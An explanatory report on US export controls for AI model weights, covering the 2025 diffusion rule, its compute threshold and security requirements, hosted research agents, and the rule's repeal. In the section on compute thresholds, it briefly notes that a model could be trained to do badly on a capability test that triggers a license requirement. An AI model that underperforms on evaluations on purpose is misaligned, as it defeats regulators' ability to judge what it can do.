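# Government controls on spreading closed AI model weights and automated research capability

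## What a closed model is, and how export licensing works

Governments have long restricted exports of weapons and of civilian goods that armies can use. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to extend these restrictions to advanced AI, covering both the files that make up a trained model and the use of a model over the internet. Some officials and analysts want to go further, by having American developers refuse to sell foreigners AI systems that can do AI research, or by putting the most advanced development under government ownership or secrecy. All these proposals aim to keep the strongest AI inside chosen companies or countries. Others want American companies to sell their AI as widely as possible, or doubt that any of the restrictions would work.

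A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the weights are a file that can be copied and moved with almost none.

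Whoever has the weights can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer, and can also change it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Quantization stores the numbers less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The controls on weights in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covered foreign-made copies altered in either way, presumably because an altered copy keeps most of what made the original worth controlling. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.)

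The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A closed model can still have a huge number of users, who send it requests but never receive the weights. A license requirement has little effect once a developer has published the weights, so the controls discussed here mostly concern closed models.

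### Three ways for a capability to cross a border

A battery laboratory outside the United States might want an AI system to plan its experiments, run its instruments and interpret the measurements. An American developer could supply a copy of the model's weights, remote access to the model, or only the finished research.

Once the laboratory has a copy of the weights, it can use the model as a research assistant indefinitely. It needs computers powerful enough to run the model, but nothing more from the developer. It can train the model on its own unpublished data, run as many copies as its hardware allows, and use it on something other than batteries without the developer noticing. The developer can withhold the next version or sue for breach of contract, but it can't delete the laboratory's copy.

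With hosted access, the weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The laboratory sends instructions and data over the internet, and the model sends back answers. Day to day, the laboratory gets much the same help as it would from having the weights, without having to buy the hardware. But the developer can monitor the account, limit its use, refuse certain kinds of work or close it, and the automated experiments stop the day the account is closed. Cutting off access may also affect more users than intended. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, switched off its Mythos and Fable models for every user in the world after the US government required a license for any foreigner's access. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

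The laboratory keeps what it has already received. A customer who collects enough answers can also train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation, and so acquire part of the capability without holding the weights.

Hosted access to a model is different from renting chips. In chip policy, "remote access" generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A customer who rents chips can bring its own model.

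The developer could also keep the whole system in-house, run the battery project itself and sell the laboratory only the result, such as a cathode recipe and the data behind it. The laboratory gains that recipe but not the ability to produce another. The developer can refuse the next commission but cannot take back the recipe, which spreads even more easily than weights because it may fit on a page. For a government that wants to keep capability at home, this is probably the tightest of the arrangements when the commission is for batteries. It is much looser when the commission is for AI research, because the buyer can use a better training method to build stronger models.

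### Research agents, used internally or sold

A research agent is an AI system that does research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, over hours or days. Agents that work on AI research could help build their own successors. Automated research capability means everything needed for that: the weights, the agents, the tools they use, and enough computing power to run many agents. A foreign buyer who obtained the weights but had few chips would have only part of this capability.

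A developer may use research agents only internally, so that its customers get the improved models but never direct the agents themselves. Or it may sell the agents, most naturally as hosted access, and a customer abroad could then use them for its own AI research, possibly in competition with the developer. A ban on foreign sales would not affect internal use, so a developer that had never sold its agents would lose nothing. Internal use can still raise an export question when some of the staff are foreign, because of how US law defines an export.

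### From the 2018 Act to the control list

American controls on dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute last expired in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and presidents then used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 Act has no expiration date. It also requires the President to set up a process for controlling "emerging and foundational" technologies, which lets the government control new technologies that no existing list covers. The State Department controls munitions separately, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions.

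The Commerce Department carries out the Act through BIS, which administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover nearly everything of US origin, but not every covered export needs a license. According to industry guidance from BIS (2024), whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

To classify an item, an exporter consults the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a description, the reasons for control and an export control classification number (ECCN), whose first two characters show the category and type of item. In 3A090, which covers certain advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, which BIS created in 2025 for the weights of advanced closed models, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (software would have a D).

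BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The important one for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists based on State Department notices. China and Russia are both in D:5, and China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The chip and AI rules usually name Macau alongside the group. They also tend to depend on where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as well as on the delivery address, so a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, falls under the stricter treatment if its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country.

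End-use controls cover cases that the list does not. They often depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge from willful avoidance of the facts. On this basis, BIS (2025) warned companies that they may need a license for activities that give access to advanced chips for AI training if they know that the resulting model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a D:5 country.

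### How officials decide on an application

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS. Within nine days of registering the application, the Commerce Department must ask for more information, grant the license, give notice of denial, return the application because no license is necessary, or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

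If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency operating committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The Congressional Research Service reports that the interagency stages have a 90-day limit, which some events pause, and that the President has no time limit.

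An application ends in approval, denial or return without action. Approval can come with conditions, and the Act (text on GovInfo) also provides for suspending or revoking a license. Revocation works well against a customer who expects further shipments, but if the customer already has the model weights, it makes further transfers illegal without removing the customer's copy.

It is unclear how carefully officials can do this work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the part of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in fiscal year 2024, although controls on Russia and China grew a great deal over that period. Officials from the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions without consulting anyone, after everyone had agreed on them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its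 standard provisions. The same office would presumably handle any scheme that required case-by-case judgments about AI models.

Whether BIS grants an export license depends largely on the review policy it announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start without that presumption. Changing the review policy can open a market even if the control list stays the same. In January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) makes case-by-case review conditional on security requirements.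 A license exception is more generous than either policy because it lets exporters who meet its terms export without applying for a license.

When BIS denies a license, it must give its legal grounds, and the applicant can appeal. One possible ground for appeal is foreign availability. If a comparable item is readily available from a non-US source in sufficient quantity, BIS may reverse the denial, because the control hurts American sellers without stopping the buyer from getting such an item. The same argument will come up wherever a foreign developer offers a model about as good as the American one.

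### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so sending a file to a foreign server is an export, just as shipping a crate abroad is. The regulations still apply after an item has left the country. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and handing it to someone else within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a license.

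Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. The regulations treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it needs a license if sending the same technology or source code to that country would need one. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run and people can't readily read.

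Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A foreign engineer who reads a controlled chip design on a colleague's screen in California has therefore received an export. Applications to license such releases are a small but steady part of BIS's work. In 2019 it reviewed 1,320 of them, about 4 percent of all the license applications it received, and roughly 44 percent of the 1,320 were for Chinese nationals. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so any rule that classes weights as technology raises the question of who at the company may handle them. Hosted access fits the definition less easily because the user sees the model's answers but never its weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic led to an active dispute over whether such access is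 an export at all.

A foreign direct product rule extends US controls to items made abroad that meet two tests set by BIS. The product scope covers how the item was made, for example whether a factory used listed US technology or equipment. The destination scope covers where the item is going or who will receive it. In the 2025 version for AI, a foreign company's closed weights met the product scope if they were advanced enough for the control list and were produced at a foreign facility whose main components included listed chips or computers subject to US rules. The destination scope was anywhere in the world. So a company with no American staff or owners could have needed a US license to send its own model abroad, because it had trained the model on those chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that BIS removed this rule, together with 4E091, effective November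 19, 2026.

Besides publishing rules that apply to everyone, BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. In the letter, BIS specifies which items or activities now need a license, how it will review applications and how to submit them. Ignoring the letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as violating any other license requirement. Several parts of the regulations give BIS this power. The provision on military intelligence, for instance, allows BIS to give such notice when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews the resulting applications with a presumption of denial.

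A letter is much quicker than a rule, and competitors may learn of it only from the press. It is probably also exempt from the congressional review that applies to general rules. Agencies must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. GAO explains that this requirement doesn't cover rules that address one identified party and its particular circumstances, which describes most is-informed letters fairly well.

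## Licensing the weights of closed models under the 2025 diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a license requirement for AI model weights that applied to every developer. The requirement was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which also extended existing controls on advanced chips to the whole world. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the restrictions on weights the first of their kind.

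Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The rule is still worth studying because anyone who wants to license weights again will have to decide which models to cover and who may hold a copy abroad.

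### Why BIS wanted to control weights

In the rule's preamble, BIS first described the harms that intelligence officials expected from advanced models, including help for non-experts who want to build chemical or biological weapons, support for cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. It then argued that the weights are the part of a model most worth guarding. The architecture (the design of the model's calculations) and supporting code are often public or can be reconstructed by an outsider, but they produce meaningless output without trained weights. Training comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Someone who obtains existing weights doesn't need to do that training, and can also remove the safeguards that stop the developer's own service from helping with dangerous requests.

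Control over weights is also easy to lose permanently. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains the weights of an advanced model and so might have all the model's capabilities permanently. A single leak could be enough, since the thief can instantly send copies anywhere. BIS therefore saw some risk in every export, even to a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Its evidence of diversion was about chips, though. Press and other public reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS inferred that the danger was greater for weights, which seems right, but the preamble doesn't cite a case of a diverted model.

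BIS wanted some access to advanced AI to spread abroad, because foreign companies might find uses for it that American ones would miss, and American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It planned to let the most advanced weights leave the country only for secure facilities, and to let everyone else use the models remotely. BIS described this as a staged diffusion, which would give officials time to study each generation of models and develop protections before its weights spread. Delaying the spread of weights is a more modest goal than denying access permanently, and the controls should be judged by how long a delay they would have achieved.

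### Counting operations

BIS needed a test that a company could apply to its own model, so it set a threshold of 10^26 for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. By this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active on every token, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

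In hardware terms, this is a very large project but not an extraordinary one. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this rate. A 100-day training run has 8.64 million seconds, which gives

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

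At 30 percent utilization, the developer would need about 39,000 chips, and a run twice as long would need half as many. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, could also cut the number of chips by up to half.

BIS defended compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, citing research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. Researchers disagree about whether to spend extra compute on more parameters or more data, but BIS found a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so a company would usually know in advance whether its next model would need a license. It could not know this if the rule relied on test scores. BIS acknowledged that better measures might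 appear and promised to consider them. Jenner & Block point out that the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, had also used a compute threshold.

BIS chose 10^26 operations partly because government experts expected models trained with that much computation, which BIS called the next generation, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS conceded that smaller models had already shown "concerning capabilities", but left them out because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have been ineffective. The threshold therefore marked where BIS thought control was still possible, which may be well above the point at which models become dangerous.

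### The fit with the chip controls

BIS designed the controls on weights and chips together because countries could get around either one without the other. A country that could buy enough chips could train a model equivalent to a controlled one, and a country short of chips could obtain a finished model instead.

The diffusion rule measured chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule's limits can be converted roughly into H100s. Companies based in 18 allied countries could generally buy the best chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Buyers in China and the other D:5 countries still faced a presumption of denial. Elsewhere, one company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year under a license exception, and BIS would presume approval of further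 licenses until a country had received about 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027. BIS could double this national quota if the government gave security assurances. Data center operators that passed vetting could receive far more, starting at about 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025 and rising to 320,000 by 2027.

BIS calculated the limits for vetted operators to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. The quotas could not entirely prevent large training runs. If a country put its full quota of 50,000 H100s in one cluster, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days on the assumptions above, although in practice the chips would belong to many different owners. BIS partly addressed this by forbidding vetted operators to train a model above the threshold outside the listed countries without permission. It also claimed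 authority over weights that foreign companies produced with such chips.

### The terms of ECCN 4E091

The new control category, 4E091, covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, with parameters defined as any values the model learns in training. Later training counted toward the total, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning would have been controlled. Collecting and curating the training data did not count. This exclusion could be disputed for data that one model generates to train another, since producing it can take a great deal of computation.

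BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had published from the license requirement. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Small companies could build products such as translation tools on open models, and independent researchers could study the models' safety.

A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without falling under the control. The preamble limits this additional training to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever is higher. The fixed allowance is higher as long as that compute stays below 8 × 10^25 operations. If it rose to 3 × 10^26, a company could add 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

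**Closed models weaker than the best open model.** BIS did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model with published weights on an aggregate of widely used performance benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. Developers could ask BIS whether a model was controlled, or decide for themselves using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

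**Foreign-made weights.** The foreign direct product rule described earlier gave BIS jurisdiction over many closed models trained abroad, but exporting them did not always require a license. A French company with such a model would have had the same license exception as an American one, though it would have needed a license to sell a copy to a Brazilian company. A controlled foreign model would have remained controlled even after further training on unlisted chips. The rule did not cover models trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction.

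BIS waived the deemed-export license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. The requirement could otherwise have been a serious problem for AI companies with foreign staff. Under the waiver, a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could work with the weights there without an export license, but a short-term visitor from a Chinese university probably could not.

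### Who could receive a copy

The list named the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on it. BIS said the listed countries had measures to prevent diversion, and economies that would encourage companies to use advanced models in ways that served the interests of the United States and its partners.

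License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) allowed exports of weights without a license application if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in a listed country. The recipient's facility could be anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The recipient had to follow three groups of security requirements, but BIS set a later compliance date for these, January 15, 2026.

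The first group covered the building and its systems. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data center met federal standards for the government's most sensitive unclassified systems. Server areas could not have windows, and the operator needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

Another group of requirements covered the weights themselves, which had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator also had to limit how fast information could flow out through every interface with access to the weights. If someone could in principle extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular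 chatbot sends out much more text than that across all its users, so the stricter requirement would have applied to most commercial services.

The last group covered staff. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and run a program to detect insider threats.

Recipients that did not qualify for AIA needed a license. Law firms' summaries disagree about which applications faced a presumption of denial because the rule is inconsistent. On one page of the preamble, BIS applies the presumption to every application for weights. On the next page, it applies the presumption only to destinations outside the list and sets a presumption of approval for those on it. The regulation itself, § 742.6(b)(14), applies the presumption of denial to end users headquartered, or with an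 ultimate parent headquartered, outside the listed countries, wherever they want to keep the copy. Regulatory text normally prevails over a preamble, so the headquarters test is the better guide.

These provisions are also in some tension with the reasons for them. BIS justified the presumption of denial by the need to scrutinize every application, because even one diversion could be disastrous. But companies from allied countries would mostly not have applied, since they had the license exception. For them, BIS relied on the security requirements and their governments.

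### One closed model in four situations

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and no published model was trained with close to that many.

The developer first wants to put a copy in a data center in France. It can use AIA if the facility meets the security requirements and the recipient is a company from a listed country, such as the developer itself, an American cloud company or a French one. If the recipient is the French subsidiary of a company headquartered in the United Arab Emirates, the developer can't use AIA. It must apply for a license and, under § 742.6(b)(14), expect a refusal, even though the copy would never leave France.

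Whether a copy can go to Brazil, which is not on the list, also depends on who would hold it. The developer can use AIA to install the model in its own secure data center in São Paulo, or in one that belongs to a Japanese cloud company. A Brazilian company that wants its own copy faces the presumption of denial. AIA does not cover facilities in China or other D:5 countries. As worded, § 742.6(b)(14) would not apply the presumption of denial to an American company's own data center in Beijing, because the company is headquartered in the United States. The developer would still need a license, however, and BIS seems very unlikely to grant one.

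If the developer keeps the weights in Virginia and sells a customer in Brazil access over the internet, it needs no license under 4E091. BIS wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. The customer's nationality makes no difference, though sanctions and the older end-use controls might still prevent a sale. If the developer also wants a copy of the weights in São Paulo so that answers arrive faster, the previous paragraph applies.

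Finally, suppose someone publishes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under BIS's test, the closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26, is exempt only if matching the open model would take more compute than that, regardless of how much the open model's developer used. If nobody could match the open model with less than 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the closed model is exempt, and 4E091 doesn't restrict where its developer may send it. If the open model's developer was wasteful and a competent rival could match it with 1.5 × 10^26, the closed model still needs a license. The closed model also can't qualify if it beats the open one on the benchmarks, because that shows 2 × 10^26 operations are enough.

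Deciding what "needed" means is the hard part. BIS noted that closed developers had proprietary methods that got more capability out of the same compute. If the figure were based on those methods, it would be lower and fewer models would be exempt. But officials could not easily check what a company could achieve with secret techniques, and a developer that classified its own model would have an incentive to assume inefficient ones.

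The exemption also depends on an average of benchmarks, so it could cover a closed model that is weaker than the best open model overall but better at, for example, finding software vulnerabilities. An adversary would have good reason to want such a model. The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have lifted American controls on some American models by publishing a strong model of its own. By BIS's reasoning, this would be the right result, because the controls would no longer be keeping much from anyone.

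### Whether compute is still a fair measure

BIS treated 10^26 operations as the mark of the next generation of models. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, soon judged that at least one released model had passed that threshold. This was consistent with the rule's design, because BIS expected developers to increase the scale of their models severalfold each year and wanted the control to apply when they did. But a fixed threshold that covers one or two models at first will cover many more after a few years of such growth, including some that are no longer especially advanced.

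The exemption for closed models less capable than the best open one would partly correct this, because it raises the effective threshold as open models improve. But it ignores foreign models that remain closed. If developers abroad offered closed models as good as American ones, American companies would still need licenses for theirs, unless someone published the weights of an equivalent model. BIS's own argument that controlling what foreigners can get elsewhere is ineffective would then count against the control.

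The more serious weakness is probably that the rule does not lower the threshold automatically. The consensus that BIS cited holds for a fixed architecture, but developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, so a model with capabilities BIS had considered too dangerous to export freely would be well below the threshold. BIS could respond only by writing a new rule. By then, copies of such models might be stored around the world, which was its reason for leaving out smaller models.

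Training compute also doesn't capture improvements made after training. A model can often do better without further training if it spends longer reasoning about each problem or has good software tools.

Compute is a particularly poor guide to how dangerous a specialized model is. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences when it explained the danger of biological weapons. Such a model may need only a small fraction of the compute of a general-purpose one, so it could easily have fallen outside the control. Conversely, a developer might use more than 10^26 operations to train a video-generation model that would be of little use to a weapons program.

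The case for using compute as a threshold is mostly that the alternatives are worse. A company can count operations from its own records and estimate the total before it commits to a training run. Capability tests come later, cost more, and give results that depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test that would trigger a license requirement. Compute therefore seems a reasonable way to decide which general-purpose models to examine more closely, as long as officials revise the threshold often. The diffusion rule went further and used compute to decide which models needed a license. Once a closed model passed the threshold and was ahead of the open ones, the requirement applied whether or not anyone had found a dangerous capability in it.

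### Research agents sold as a hosted service

Suppose a company in Brazil uses an American AI research agent to improve how it trains its own AI models. The agent runs in Virginia, reads the company's code, plans experiments and sends back the results. 4E091 does not apply, however capable the agent is, because the weights stay in Virginia. BIS deliberately left such use uncontrolled. It presented remote access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed safe. Even in its conditions for vetted data centers abroad, BIS wrote that it would prohibit API access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

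The control could still have applied to what the agent produced. If the agent had used more than 10^26 operations to train a new closed model on American servers, sending the weights to the customer in Brazil would have been an export under 4E091. BIS also warned cloud companies to treat a request for help training such a model as a red flag if the customer was headquartered outside the listed countries. The warning covered rented chips and "other computing products or services", a phrase that could reasonably include a research agent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

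But an agent can be very useful to an AI developer without training a model that large. It might run a series of small experiments and find a more efficient training method, which the customer could then use on its own chips. BIS clearly saw the value of such methods, because its security requirements put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-security category as the weights. However, the new control category, 4E091, covered only the weights, so the Brazilian company could have used the agent for months and kept every technique it found without anyone needing a license under 4E091.

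## The case for selling American AI abroad, and the repeal of the rule

Most critics of the diffusion rule thought it controlled too much. They objected to American officials rationing advanced AI among friendly countries, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department sided with them. The rule "would have stifled American innovation", the department said, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also reports a diplomatic complaint that the rule had caused tension with trading partners by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, promised an "inclusive strategy" toward trusted countries that would still keep the technology from adversaries. Even the official policy of selling widely therefore excludes some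 buyers, chiefly China.

The White House developed the argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which proposed selling the full range of American AI products, from chips and models to applications and technical standards, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. The White House argued that countries that could not buy from the United States would turn to its rivals. An executive order the same month told the Commerce Department to set up a program in which groups of companies offer complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The packages must still comply with export controls.

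### Dependence, revenue and Chinese substitutes

Suppose a health ministry in Kenya buys one of these packages. Its programmers write software that sends requests to an American model, its staff learn what the model does well, and its records end up in formats that American tools use. Changing suppliers later would mean redoing much of this work. If the United States refuses the sale, the ministry will build its software, skills and records around another country's system, and a better American offer five years later may not win it back. This is probably the best argument for selling early, before officials know exactly how risky the technology is.

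Dependence also gives the United States influence, since the supplier can refuse updates or close accounts. But customers who expect this have a reason to look elsewhere from the start. Washington can't use this influence often without losing it, and the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users reduced it.

The revenue argument is that a company pays to develop a model or chip once, however many customers it has, so foreign sales spread that cost and help pay for the next generation. Restrictions can be expensive for the seller. When BIS required licenses for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to the National Law Review. It is harder to say how much a lost sale reduces research. If chips are scarce, one that can't go to Malaysia may go to a buyer in Texas instead, and the manufacturer loses little. The argument is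 stronger when supply is plentiful, or when the seller has made a product for one market, as Nvidia had with the H20.

American companies mainly stressed the danger of Chinese competition. Nvidia objected to the diffusion rule as soon as it appeared, arguing that worldwide controls would weaken American leadership without improving security. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent in four years, and that export controls had spurred its Chinese rivals. Microsoft argued that customers in countries outside the list of 18 allies would doubt that they could get enough American computing power in future, and would start looking for other suppliers even before the quotas affected them.

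Huang's figures fit the argument, but they come from a company with a large stake in the outcome, and the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips anyway. They also concern a market that the United States was deliberately restricting, so they are weaker evidence about what Brazil or Poland would do. Besides relying on competition, Commerce gave buyers a legal reason to choose American hardware over Chinese. In the same week that it abandoned the diffusion rule, it warned companies in any country that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) explains. Its reasoning was that the chips had probably been made in breach of those controls.

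These arguments are mostly about chips, and not all of them apply to model weights. Someone who wants foreigners to rely on American AI should prefer to sell access rather than hand over weights, and the diffusion rule encouraged the same choice. But the substitution argument is stronger for models than for chips, because a Chinese chipmaker can supply only as many chips as its factories produce, while anyone can download an open Chinese model. In July 2026, US government evaluators judged one such model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

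### What the rule's defenders replied

Defenders of the rule could answer that it blocked much less than its critics implied, since it required no new license applications for most allied purchases, moderate orders from other countries, or hosted access. The quotas also gave Washington something to trade for security assurances, and it has less to offer if the United States sells freely to everyone outside the embargoed countries.

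Anthropic published a defense of the rule in April 2025 and asked for some parts to be stricter. It wanted BIS to lower the amount that buyers in second-tier countries could purchase without review, since smugglers might exploit small orders. Other supporters doubted that China could replace American suppliers soon, because Chinese factories were struggling to make enough advanced chips for customers at home. If they were right, the United States could impose conditions for a few years without losing the market. That argument depends on how quickly Chinese chip production grows, and it has little bearing on models, which don't have to be manufactured.

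Events in Southeast Asia support the defenders' point that selling chips widely to friendly countries can also supply China with computing power. After the United States tightened its chip controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Companies there built data centers and rented computing power to Chinese customers, who could no longer lawfully buy the chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The diffusion rule might not have prevented this, because its quotas limited how many chips a country received, and a data center within the quota might still have rented computing power to Chinese customers.

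The administration still continued to loosen controls on favored partners. In July 2026 Commerce allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates to obtain many sensitive American products without a license, including AI chips and technology for producing oil and gas (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The diffusion rule had left the Emirates off its list of allies.

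### From press release to repeal

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations after May 2025, when people often say the government rescinded it. Commerce immediately stopped enforcing the rule and issued two versions of a press release on the rescission. The PDF, dated May 12, described the rescission as "initiated", and the web page, dated May 13, described it as "announced". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

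The older chip controls stayed in force. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were located.

In February 2026 Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the draft was withdrawn in March. The docket was titled "Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which suggests that officials were considering more than a simple repeal.

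Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the rescission was a rule that Commerce had to send to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO treated the press release as two actions. It found that Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission because it was not yet final. But GAO found that the policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule was a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it before it took effect.

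Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies can choose which violations to pursue, but contrasted this case with a 12-month grace period for student loans, when the Education Department suspended some penalties but borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. Commerce had set aside every obligation in the diffusion rule, for every company, with no end date. It had also claimed that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to present the decision as a purely internal matter.

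The decision had little practical effect. GAO did not order Commerce to enforce the rule, and enforcement did not resume. Congress could have canceled the non-enforcement policy by disapproving it, but that required the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and was unlikely to succeed because the policy came from his own administration. The decision mattered more because it confirmed that the controls on weights were still law. A company that sent covered weights to a Brazilian customer without a license in mid-2026 was relying on the government's promise not to act. As the National Law Review pointed out that July, officials could have withdrawn the promise without a new rule or notice.

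In its regulatory plan, also from that summer, Commerce promised to issue a replacement by the end of September that "will formally rescind" the diffusion rule. The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that took effect on November 19, about seven weeks late.

According to Holland & Knight, the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights (§ 734.9(l)), the license exception for sending weights to companies from allied countries, and the program for vetted data centers. It also removed the worldwide license requirement for chips.

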